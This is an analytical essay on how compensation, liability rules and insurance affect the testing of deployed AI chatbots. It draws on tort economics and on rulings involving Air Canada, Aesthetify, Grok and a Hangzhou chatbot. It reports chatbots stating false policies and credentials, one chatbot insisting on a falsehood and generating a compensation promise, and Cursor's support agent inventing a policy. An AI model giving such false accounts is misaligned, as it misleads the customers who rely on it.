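# How compensation, redress and insurance affect the testing and monitoring of AI systems

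## How the prospect of paying for errors affects care

Companies and public agencies use AI systems to answer customers, assess claims and decide who receives a benefit. When an error costs someone money, the organisation may have to compensate them because a court orders it, an industry scheme requires it, or bad press is costing more than compensation would. Compensation helps the person who lost money. Economists and lawyers also expect the prospect of paying to change behaviour, because it gives organisations a reason to look for errors before they cause losses.

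The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own service or decisions, whether or not it built the system. *Oversight* is the deployer's work to find and correct errors through testing before release, monitoring in use, human review and repair. *Redress* means remedying harm to a person through money, correction or apology.

A small case from Toronto shows how a customer can get redress for a chatbot's error. In 2026 Zack Giacomelli asked a BMW dealership to buy back his 2021 X3. The dealership's chatbot, Quinn, offered him C$27,162.79 by text, which would have covered what he still owed on the car, and replied that his counter-offer of C$28,000 "sounds reasonable", according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Moments later a sales consultant phoned to withdraw the offer, and the dealership then proposed C$20,000, about C$7,000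 less than the chatbot's original offer. It reinstated that original offer after CBC News contacted it. Its sales manager said that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli owed for the amount the dealership would pay, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay 5000 Extra for Used X3* (2026).

Giacomelli got his money through publicity, and a court might not have awarded it. The car dealers' association UCDA thought that no enforceable contract existed, though Air Canada did have to honour its own chatbot's mistaken advice in 2024. In some trades a customer can also go to an ombudsman, an independent body that decides complaints without a court case, or to a compensation fund, which pays harmed people under set rules and often without proof of fault. Whichever route the customer takes, an insurer may bear the cost in the deployer's place.

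### The economic model of care

The standard account of how liability affects care dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Posner (2005) recalled in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* that until then, the only economic question about accident law was how best to compensate victims. Calabresi, a legal scholar, thought the main purpose of accident law was to reduce the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. He wanted to place responsibility on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm for the least money.

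The economist Steven Shavell has set out the mathematics, most accessibly in a survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Let *x* be what the deployer spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if one happens. More care makes accidents less likely, but each extra pound buys a smaller reduction than the one before. Society's total cost is

*x + p(x)h*

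and it is lowest where the last pound of care prevents exactly one pound of expected harm. A deployer that must pay *h* every time faces the same sum, so self-interest takes it to the same level of care.

Now suppose that only some errors lead to a claim. Call that share the *claim rate*, *q*, and assume for the moment that every claim succeeds in full. The deployer's cost becomes

*x + q p(x)h*

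while society's stays where it was, because unclaimed harm is still harm. The deployer now stops spending when the last pound of care saves it one pound in payments. At a claim rate of one in four, that last pound is still preventing four pounds of harm, and further care that would be well worth having goes unbought.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to firms that deploy AI agents. Its key variable is the "priced liability wedge", meaning how much of the harm from unchecked output the firm has to pay for. In the model, firms spend more on checking as this exposure and the scale of deployment increase, and less as the AI system becomes better behaved. Where nobody pays for failures, or the harm is spread thinly over many people, spending drops to the minimum feasible level. The paper deduces these results from assumptions about profit-seeking firms, without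 data on what deployers spend.

Evidence from other fields gives the model some support. Posner pointed to a small but growing body of research, much of it on car accidents, which finds that liability for carelessness reduces accidents, partly through its effect on insurance premiums. Shavell was more guarded about driving. He wrote that about half of all American accident litigation concerns cars, yet drivers may be careful mainly because they fear injury or prosecution. A deployer has fewer reasons to be careful besides the prospect of paying. Nobody at the dealership risked injury when Quinn misread a number, so the main other reason was the fear of losing customers.

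### A worked example: the chatbot and the 40% threshold

Suppose a company's chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a year, and one per cent of them are wrong in a way that costs the customer £100. Those 10,000 errors cause £1,000,000 of harm a year. The company could run tests for £200,000 a year that would halve the errors.

Testing prevents 5,000 errors and so £500,000 of harm. For society it is plainly worth buying, with a net gain of £300,000. The company, though, saves only the payments it would otherwise have made. If every customer claims, it saves £500,000. If one in ten claims, it saves £50,000 and loses £150,000 on the deal. The break-even point is the claim rate at which the savings equal the testing bill:

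*q* × £500,000 = £200,000, so *q* = 40%

Above 40%, testing pays for itself. Below it, a company that looks only at its payments will leave the errors alone.

The threshold depends on the details, sometimes strongly. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Claim rate above which testing pays |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Each claim also costs the company £50 to handle | 27% |
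| The same tests cover 10,000,000 answers | 4% |
| Only half of all claims succeed | 80% |
| The chatbot's supplier reimburses half of each payment | 80% |
| The error rate before testing is 0.5% | 80% |

Scale matters most here. A test suite costs about the same whether the chatbot serves one million enquiries or ten million, so a large deployer may find testing worthwhile even when hardly anyone complains, while a small firm with the same chatbot does not. The last row is different, because a fall in testing below an error rate of 0.4% is not a failure of the liability system. When errors are that rare, the same tests prevent so little harm that they cost more than they save, even if every customer claims.

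### Fault-based and strict liability

So far the company has paid for every successful claim, however carefully it tested, which is called *strict liability*. Under *fault-based liability*, or negligence, the company would pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Fault-based liability is the usual rule. Shavell noted that strict liability mainly covers especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

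In the simplest version of the model, strict liability and a fault rule produce the same level of care. Under strict liability, the deployer weighs each pound it spends on care against the payments it saves. Under a fault rule, it spends enough to meet the legal standard and no more, because meeting the standard removes its liability.

Because liability disappears when a company takes reasonable care, the fault rule gives companies a stronger incentive to test. Suppose a court treats the £200,000 of testing as reasonable care. A company that tests then pays nothing, even for the 5,000 errors that remain, while a company that does not test is liable for all 10,000. Testing now saves *q* × £1,000,000 instead of *q* × £500,000, so the value of *q* above which it saves more than it costs falls from 40% to 20%. Shavell argues more generally that expected liability jumps from zero to a large sum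 as soon as care falls below the standard, so the rule can secure proper care even when payments are somewhat less than the harm.

The jump depends on how courts treat causation. If each customer must show that testing would have caught the particular error that hurt them, the untested company pays only for the 5,000 errors it could have prevented, and the threshold returns to 40%. Customers also have more to prove under a fault rule, which makes each disputed case more expensive and is likely to deter some people from claiming. That drop in claims could cancel out most of the benefit of a lower threshold.

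A fault rule is also harder for courts to apply than strict liability, because the judge must work out how much care was right and how much the deployer took, as well as the harm. Under the formula American courts have from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a party is careless if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. The chatbot company fails this test because it saved £200,000 by leaving £500,000 of expected harm in place. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of blame for AI harms, argues that AI makes such calculations easier to prove, because an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses the formula needs. It would also treat a developer's failure to run rigorous adversarial tests, in which testers try to break the system's safeguards, as strong evidence of a lack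 of care. The same reasoning applies to a deployer that launches a chatbot without first trying to mislead it.

A court can see whether a company bought a test suite or appointed a reviewer, but it can hardly see how attentively the reviewer read the four-hundredth answer of the day. A court cannot include care it cannot observe in the standard of care, so a fault rule gives the company no reason to take that care. Strict liability does, because the company pays for the errors the reviewer misses whether or not anyone can prove the reviewer was inattentive.

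Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. If courts sometimes misjudge how careful a firm was, the firm may take more care than the standard demands, as a margin of safety. Shavell's survey shows this holds when the courts' mistakes are fairly small. Nobody yet knows exactly what testing of AI systems courts will consider reasonable, so some cautious deployers could test more than they need to. Firms could also give up on meeting a standard they cannot identify, and I would not expect the model to predict which will happen.

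A careful deployer that pays nothing under a fault rule also has no reason to consider using the system less. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, drew this distinction between the level of care and the level of activity. Suppose the chatbot saves the company £600,000 a year compared with telephone staff who make no such errors. After paying for the tests, the company is £400,000 better off, while its customers still lose £500,000. Under strict liability, if customers claimed for every error, the company would go back to telephone staff, or at least stop using the chatbot for questions where mistakes are expensive.

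### Why payments fall short of the harm

Many people harmed by AI errors never find out. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no refund is due, the customer will often believe it, and an applicant who receives £100 too little may have nothing to compare the amount with. Others know they have lost money but cannot tell that an AI system caused the loss.

People who do notice an error must decide whether a claim is worth the trouble. In Shavell's model, people sue only when their loss exceeds the cost of suing, so injurers may not take even very cheap precautions. In his example, a harm of 100 is certain unless the injurer spends 1 on care, which cuts the probability to 1%. If suing costs 200, nobody sues, the injurer spends nothing, and the harm always occurs. If the threat of suit were credible, the injurer would spend the 1, and the total expected cost to society would be 4. Chatbot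 errors that cost people £100 each fit this pattern closely. American estimates in the same survey suggest that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that reaches a victim. Courts are therefore a poor route for claiming small sums, and much depends on whether there is a free or cheap alternative.

Claimants can also struggle to prove their case, though European law has moved in their favour. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which must be retained for at least six months. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes these logs as evidence that claimants previously lacked. The EU's new Product Liability Directive also shifts the burden of proof where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. However, most shop chatbots are not classed as high-risk, and a log helps only a customer who already suspects an error.

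Contract terms can reduce payments further. A deployer may state that its chatbot's answers are for information only, or cap what it will pay. Customers could choose a firm that guarantees its answers, but those who underestimate the risk see little value in a guarantee, as Shavell observes of warranties, so the firm that offers one looks expensive to them. Contracts also divide losses between the deployer and its supplier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these contracts do not allocate the loss as far as the person harmed is concerned, and that any party able to reduce the harm will do too little to prevent it if that party faces none of the loss. In its example, a human supervisor who approves the last step is blamed for an error, while the designer of the faulty component that caused it is not.

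Finally, the deployer may be unable to pay. A firm with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it cannot lose more than it has (Shavell, 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). If the chatbot company had only £300,000 in assets and every customer claimed, testing would not help it under strict liability, because its debts would exceed its assets with or without the tests and it would lose everything. Under a fault rule, it could spend £200,000 on testing, owe nothing and keep £100,000. Inability to pay therefore weakens the incentive to test under both rules, but it does so at a higher level of assets under strict liability.

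In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who are never taken to court from those who are but cannot pay. Both take too little care, but the remedies differ. If only one error in ten leads to a claim, awarding £1,000 for each £100 loss claimed would restore the full incentive to take care. This follows Shavell's rule of dividing the harm by the chance of having to pay. A larger award has no effect on a firm that has no money to pay it. Requiring the firm to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets may do more, as may making a richer party, such as a main contractor, liable for the firm's errors.

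### Other routes from redress to care

Claims can be useful even when the claim rate is below 40%. The deployer can learn from each complaint where its system fails, and sometimes the repair costs far less than £200,000. If two hundred customers report the same wrong answer about refunds, correcting one page of source text may remove the error for thousands of others who never wrote in. But complaints must reach someone who can change the system, and they may not if a legal or customer-service team settles them one at a time.

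Fear of liability can also lead firms to suppress information about what went wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an AI insurance market, warns that after an incident, firms and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and suppress the findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It reports signs of this in cyber insurance. Test results that would show reasonable care in one case may show in another that the firm knew about a defect and didn't fix it, so fault-based liability rewards testing but also gives firms a reason to record less. The paper's proposed remedies include disclosure duties and anonymised reporting to a government database.

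Publicity made the Toronto dealer pay when the law might not have, and it can cost a firm much more than the original error. But publicity is erratic, since a reporter is more likely to call about a chatbot that buys a car than about ten thousand small overcharges. Shavell shows that if customers could observe each firm's risk, they would favour careful firms and liability would be unnecessary. If customers know only the average risk in the industry, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and without liability no firm will take care. People who depend on a public agency's decision usually cannot go elsewhere.

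Insurance can reduce care because it moves the payment to someone else, an effect called *moral hazard*. If an insurer pays all the chatbot company's claims for a fixed premium, testing saves the company nothing, whatever the claim rate. The incentive returns if the insurer can check the testing and lower the premium to reflect it. At a claim rate of 50%, the tests would save the insurer £250,000 in claims, enough to fund a discount larger than the testing bill. Shavell expected linking premiums to care to work better for equipment that an insurer can inspect than for conduct it cannot see, which suggests that insurers will find it easier to require a test report than to ensure that human reviewers stay vigilant.

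Insurers can also leave part of each loss with the policyholder, monitor its behaviour, or make cover conditional on certain safeguards. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that such measures sometimes more than offset moral hazard, making insured firms more careful than uninsured ones. Trout works for an AI insurance company and writes mainly about the developers of the most advanced models. Trout nonetheless finds much less potential for this effect in small risks and in accidents involving a firm's own products, where market pressure already supplements liability. Most everyday chatbot errors are of that kind.

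Any real arrangement for redress can therefore be judged by four questions. Who pays in the end: the deployer, its supplier, its insurer, other firms through a levy, or the taxpayer? How often does a harmful error lead to a payment? Does a deployer pay less if it can prove it took care, for example by testing thoroughly? What did the deployer do differently afterwards? The last question is the hardest to answer, because firms rarely publish their testing budgets, and a system withdrawn after a scandal may have been due for replacement anyway.

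## Wrong statements by company chatbots: court rulings in Canada, Germany and China

Court judgments about chatbot errors record what a company had to pay, which of its arguments failed and, occasionally, what it changed. Judges in Canada, Germany and China have all refused to treat a chatbot as a person that can be held responsible in the company's place. They differ on whether a company can avoid liability by taking care, which affects what it gains from testing.

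### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal decides small claims in British Columbia, and it decided this one on written evidence alone.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate using a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the airline ruled out requests made after the journey.

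Moffatt relied on the answer and bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38. An Air Canada representative had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed applying for it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November and then exchanged emails with the airline for almost three months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the answer, a representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline also offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

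Moffatt claimed C$880 without a lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could not claim after travelling. It also denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including its chatbot. It relied on terms in its tariff, the conditions on which it carries passengers, but did not give the tribunal a copy of them. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers therefore found that it had not proved a contractual defence.

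Rivers treated the claim as one of *negligent misrepresentation*, which can arise when a seller does not take reasonable care to make its statements accurate. Moffatt had to prove five elements, each on the balance of probabilities:

- **A duty of care.** Air Canada owed one because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
- **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own policy.
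- **Negligence.** Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
- **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not.
- **Loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Rivers wrote that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He answered that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) attributes the quoted words to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase of an argument the airline had not explained.

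Rivers's finding on care is the weakest part of the decision. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision mentions no evidence of how anyone tested or monitored it. He inferred a lack of care because the airline did not explain why its bereavement page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another. These points support Moffatt's decision to trust the answer but show little about what the airline did to prevent errors.

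Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regretted this gap. He thought Air Canada might have defended itself by explaining how it trained and tested the chatbot, and he suspected that later cases would look at this closely. The obvious evidence would have been dated tests comparing the chatbot's answers with the fare rules, and a record of the errors found and when staff corrected them. Sookman later added that, according to a Canadian Bar Association magazine, the chatbot did not use AI. If so, the wrong answer was probably fixed text that many customers saw, and an employee could have checked it against the policy page in minutes.

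The tribunal awarded a total of C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 for tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and the price of the same flights at the bereavement fare. The decision contains two addition errors of C$10 each. Correctly added, its figures for fares, charges and taxes give a difference of C$670.88.

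What Air Canada changed is less clear. The airline had noted the faulty answer a year before the ruling, when Moffatt complained. Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's website shortly after the ruling, but the airline did not confirm removing it. Even a confirmed removal would not show that the award caused it, or that the airline tested its next system more thoroughly.

### Aesthetify's specialist titles

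A German case concerned Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments such as Botox injections. Its two managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Neither has completed the further training that doctors in Germany need to use a specialist title. On 3 April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In answer to two further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

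A week later the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Aesthetify a warning letter. The association demanded €260 for its costs and a signed undertaking to stop making the claims, with a penalty for any breach. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. Before switching it back on, the company added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist doctor), and a filter that removed the word from the answers. Aesthetify admitted a "regrettable technical oversight" but refused to sign or pay, so the association sued.

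The claim was for unfair competition. German law prohibits misleading commercial practices that could lead consumers into a decision they would not otherwise have made. A qualified consumer association can bring such a claim without having to find a patient who chose Aesthetify because of a false title or who lost money.

Aesthetify mainly argued that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct. It said the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody could tell whether the question, the training data or a missing safeguard had produced a particular answer. An outside contractor had built the system using only the company's website text and FAQs, which contained no false claims about the directors. The company also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

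The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of these arguments on 12 May 2026. It treated the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify used to communicate with potential patients. It took the company's quick repair as proof that Aesthetify could control the answers. The court also saw no evidence that consumers routinely check what chatbots tell them. The judges thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they regard machines as less prone to error than people. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust the answers.

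Because the false statements counted as the company's own conduct, the court did not need to decide whether Aesthetify had been careful. It still found that the company could reasonably have prevented the errors before launch. People considering cosmetic procedures were obviously likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and Aesthetify advertised the genuine specialist titles of other current and former doctors. The company later fixed the errors easily, so it could have done so earlier. The contractor's failures also counted against Aesthetify. The court did not decide whether a company would also be responsible for errors that a user provoked with leading questions.

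The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the three claims and to pay the €260 plus interest and the costs of the case. Each further culpable breach could bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of the managing directors. The earlier repair did not prevent the injunction, because German law presumes a risk of repetition, which a company can usually remove only by signing an undertaking with a penalty. The ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

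DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and German cases as possible signs of a trend towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for their chatbots' statements. In Hamm, the association could obtain an injunction without proving fault. In British Columbia, Moffatt had to prove negligence, but the tribunal inferred it from a wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain the error. If Aesthetify breaches the German injunction, it can be fined only if the breach was culpable, so records of thorough testing could help the company at that stage.

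Other German courts have applied similar reasoning to AI companies. LG Hamburg (2025) concerned a post on the social network X from the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The post claimed that a large share of the campaign group Campact's money came from federal funds. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*, Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered no evidence for the claim. The Hamburg Regional Court granted a preliminary injunction on 23 September 2025, again with fines of up to €250,000 for a breach. It held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the account. It also thought that users would give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok described them as based on facts. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported that a Munich court held Google directly responsible in 2026 for the content of AI summaries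 in its search results.

### The Hangzhou ruling

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. On 29 June 2025, a user surnamed Liang asked the chatbot about applying to a college, and its answer contained false information about one of the college's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot kept stating that the campus existed, then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if the information was wrong. After he supplied details from the college's official website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court.

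He did so, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and operated the chatbot. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes the campus as invented. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports instead that the chatbot gave the wrong location for the main campus, and that the user was asking on behalf of a sibling.

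The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Some accounts date the decision to January 2026, when the press reported it widely. *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (CTILS, 2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025, citing a notice that the court published on 29 December. As of February 2026, the court had not published the judgment itself.

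The fullest account is 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a legal newspaper from Zhejiang province. The user had argued for compensation both because the chatbot had promised it and because the false information had harmed him. On the second argument, the court first had to choose between fault-based and strict liability. It chose a fault rule for four reasons:

- A general chatbot is a service, without the specific purpose or workable quality standard that a product has.
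- Its answers are not usually highly dangerous.
- Its provider cannot adequately foresee or control what it generates.
- Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The court then described what reasonable care requires of a provider. The provider must strictly screen out content prohibited by law. It must also warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them immediately when they have a lot at stake. For ordinary accuracy, it must use industry-standard measures, but it need not guarantee that every answer is correct. According to the King & Wood Mallesons lawyers, the court would expect more of chatbots in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling.

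The company met this standard. It had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and bases its answer on them. The lawyers add that the company had completed the security filings and assessments required in China and had shown the court several layers of safeguards. These accounts include no measured error rate, so the court seems to have relied on the precautions the company took, with little evidence of how well they worked.

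The user would have lost even if the company had been careless. He claimed that the false information had made him miss a chance to apply and spend time and money checking it and pursuing the case, but he gave the court no evidence of loss. The court also found that the error had not materially influenced the application decision.

Xiao Wan, who heads the court's cross-border trade division, argued in a comment published with the newspaper report that strict liability could discourage innovation at an early stage, while a fault rule lets courts raise the standard of care as the technology develops. That works only if the industry's usual precautions keep improving. If courts compare a provider with the industry average, it gains no legal advantage from being more accurate than its competitors, and providers could meet the standard indefinitely without any of them measuring errors.

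Air Canada would not necessarily have won in Hangzhou. The Chinese company ran a general chatbot that people could ask about anything, so it could not check every possible answer in advance. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about Air Canada, and the airline had written the correct refund rule itself. The cosmetic clinic Aesthetify knew which specialist titles its directors held. A court could apply the same fault test to all three companies and reasonably expect Air Canada and Aesthetify to test their chatbots on the questions customers were most likely to ask.

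### Promises and disclaimers

A chatbot can misstate a company's policy or promise something on the company's behalf. If a promise forms a contract, the customer can claim what the company promised. If a statement is merely misleading, the customer can usually claim only the loss from relying on it.

In the Hangzhou case, a user might have received 100,000 yuan if a chatbot's promise of compensation had bound the company. The court held that it did not, because an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a binding promise, either for itself or as the company's agent. The court also found that the company had not used the chatbot to communicate an offer, that nothing suggested it had agreed to be bound by the chatbot's output, and that the user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.

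A company can still make a contract through a computer. Sookman cites *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), in which an American court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had processed. An insurer that sets up a computer to renew policies clearly intends customers to rely on the renewals. A dealership that lets its chatbot negotiate the price of a car, as the BMW dealer in Toronto did, gives customers much more reason to think an offer is genuine than the operator of a general chatbot does.

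Schneier on Security argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, as it does human agents. That would give deployers a strong reason to limit what a chatbot can offer. But it would also reward people who manipulate chatbots into making absurd offers, unless courts required the customer to have reasonably believed the offer.

Moffatt avoided these questions by basing the claim on a misleading statement, so the chatbot's answer did not have to be a contractual promise. The airline had to pay because Moffatt had relied on the answer when buying tickets.

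Disclaimers had different effects in the three countries. The Hangzhou court counted prominent warnings as part of reasonable care. In Hamm, the company could not excuse a false statement by arguing that people know AI makes mistakes. Air Canada did not appear to rely on a website disclaimer, so the tribunal did not have to consider one. However, Rivers's view that customers need not double-check the site suggests that a general warning might not have helped much.

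Part of this disagreement makes economic sense. A student who asks a general chatbot about a college can check the college's website more easily than the chatbot's provider can verify facts about every college in China, so the student is what Calabresi calls the cheapest cost avoider. When a company's chatbot answers questions about the company's own refund policy, the company is the cheapest cost avoider. If 10,000 customers each spend five minutes checking an answer, they spend more than 800 hours in total, while the company could check it once for everyone.

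A warning is also much cheaper than a test programme, so if a court accepts the warning as a complete defence, a company that considers only its legal costs will add the warning and skip the tests. The Hangzhou court weakened this incentive by requiring technical measures as well.

### Whether small awards can pay for testing

The C$812.02 awarded against Air Canada is far too little to pay for a serious testing programme. The table shows how many such awards a company would have to avoid each year to recover its testing costs. The last column adds C$2,000 of staff time per case. The testing and staff costs are illustrative.

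| Yearly cost of testing | Awards to avoid at C$812.02 each | Awards to avoid if each case also costs C$2,000 in staff time |
|---|---|---|
| C$20,000 | 25 | 8 |
| C$200,000 | 247 | 72 |
| C$1,000,000 | 1,232 | 356 |

If 1% of harmed customers bring a successful claim, far below the 40% threshold in the earlier worked example, 247 awards would mean 24,700 harmed customers. Most deployers' chatbots are unlikely to harm that many people in a year.

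Repairing a known error is much cheaper than looking for unknown ones. If correcting one answer takes an employee a day and costs C$500, avoiding a single award like Moffatt's more than covers the expense. Small awards can therefore give a company a reason to fix the errors customers report but almost no reason to look for others. The companies' known behaviour fits this pattern. Air Canada noted the faulty answer after Moffatt complained, and Aesthetify repaired its chatbot after the association's letter.

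Air Canada's handling of the case also shows that companies do not always minimise their costs. It could have refunded about C$650 in February 2023, but it spent staff time on the dispute, paid more in the end, and its case became the standard example of a chatbot error. It may have worried that one refund would encourage other customers to claim, or the complaint may never have reached anyone who could settle it.

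### Injunctions and publicity

An injunction can matter more to a company than compensation. Aesthetify could be fined up to €250,000 for one further breach, more than 900 times the €260 it had to pay the association. If the fine were the maximum, a safeguard that cut the chance of it by four percentage points would be worth €10,000 to the company. The actual fine for a first breach could be much lower, but even a fraction of the maximum would justify adding a word filter and an instruction in the chatbot's prompt.

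Enforcement by associations also does not depend on harmed customers, who rarely notice an error or bother to claim. Anyone can question a public chatbot, and an association could put the same hundred questions to every cosmetic clinic chatbot in Germany. A company that expected this would have a reason to test its chatbot with similar questions first. The threat of enforcement may be enough to make a company act. Aesthetify switched off its chatbot more than a year before the judgment.

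An injunction focuses a company's attention on the claims it prohibits. The order against Aesthetify concerns three false titles, so the company could comply while its chatbot still gave wrong prices or wrong advice about side effects. The company's repair, a filter that removes every mention of the word *Facharzt*, also prevents the chatbot from telling patients about a doctor who really is a specialist. The company reduced errors by giving less information, which may be sensible where mistakes are serious, but this did not make the underlying system more accurate.

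A chatbot's wrong statement can cost a company more through bad publicity than through a court ruling. In April 2025, users of the AI programming tool Cursor complained that the software logged them out when they switched computers. An AI support agent told one of them by email that each subscription was limited to one device, a policy that did not exist. The reply spread on Reddit, and some customers announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, then said publicly that there was no such policy and apologised. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails.

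Cursor responded without being sued. It had unusually strong reasons to do so, because customers could cancel at once and many of them were programmers who discussed their tools online. Its standard plan was $20 a month, so losing a thousand subscribers for a year would cost it $240,000, roughly as much as 400 awards the size of Moffatt's. The thousand is only illustrative, as Cursor did not publish how many customers it lost. However, the change it announced was a label, which alerts customers to possible errors but does not make the answers more accurate.

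For these companies, the threat of an injunction and the loss of customers were probably stronger incentives than small awards. Both took effect mainly after someone had noticed an error. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray*, a law firm's commentary on the Aesthetify case, points out that operators can hardly foresee every answer and will often learn of a violation only from the faulty output. It therefore advises them to act quickly once they receive a complaint, which is sound legal advice but relies on the first customers to find the errors.

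### Rewards for documented care and for fewer errors

After the Hangzhou ruling, Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG advised companies to keep a "litigation-ready compliance record", including incident logs and dated versions of user warnings. Under a fault rule, such records are valuable because they can defeat a claim even when the chatbot was wrong. A company can also use the same test report in every case, so the cost of proving that it took care does not rise much with the number of claims.

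A company's records do not always show how well it tested its chatbot. Suppose one company tests carefully but keeps no results, while another keeps detailed records of a test that covered only easy questions. The second company may find it easier to satisfy a court, although its chatbot makes more mistakes. Judges could reduce this problem by asking which questions the company tested, how often the answers were wrong and what it did about the errors. The tribunal in the Air Canada case could not ask much of this in a written case over C$880, because expert evidence would have cost more than the claim.

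Under strict liability, a company cannot use test results as a defence, but it has a reason to keep reducing errors after it has reached the industry standard. That reason is weak when awards are small and few people claim. After the Aesthetify case, DLA Piper recommended testing, monitoring and auditing chatbots. For most companies, the fine for a repeated breach is a stronger financial reason to follow that advice than compensation is.

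California's AB 316, a 2025 law, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper. This rules out the argument that Rivers found remarkable. The defendant can still offer evidence on whether it could have foreseen the harm and whether others were also at fault. A company that had tested its chatbot might use the results to show that an error was unforeseeable.

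### What European Union law covers

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). It imposes strict liability for defective products and counts software and AI systems as products. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*.

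The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for professional purposes. It also removes the old €500 minimum and the ceiling on liability, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains. A patient injured after following a medical chatbot's wrong instructions might therefore have a claim against the developer, if the patient can show that the software was defective and caused the injury.

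Purely financial loss, by contrast, should not by itself trigger liability under the directive, according to one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its legal provisions). A passenger who loses money on a fare, as Moffatt did, or a customer who misses a refund because of a chatbot's mistake, has suffered no injury and no damage to property or data. Both would have to rely on other law, such as national contract or negligence law.

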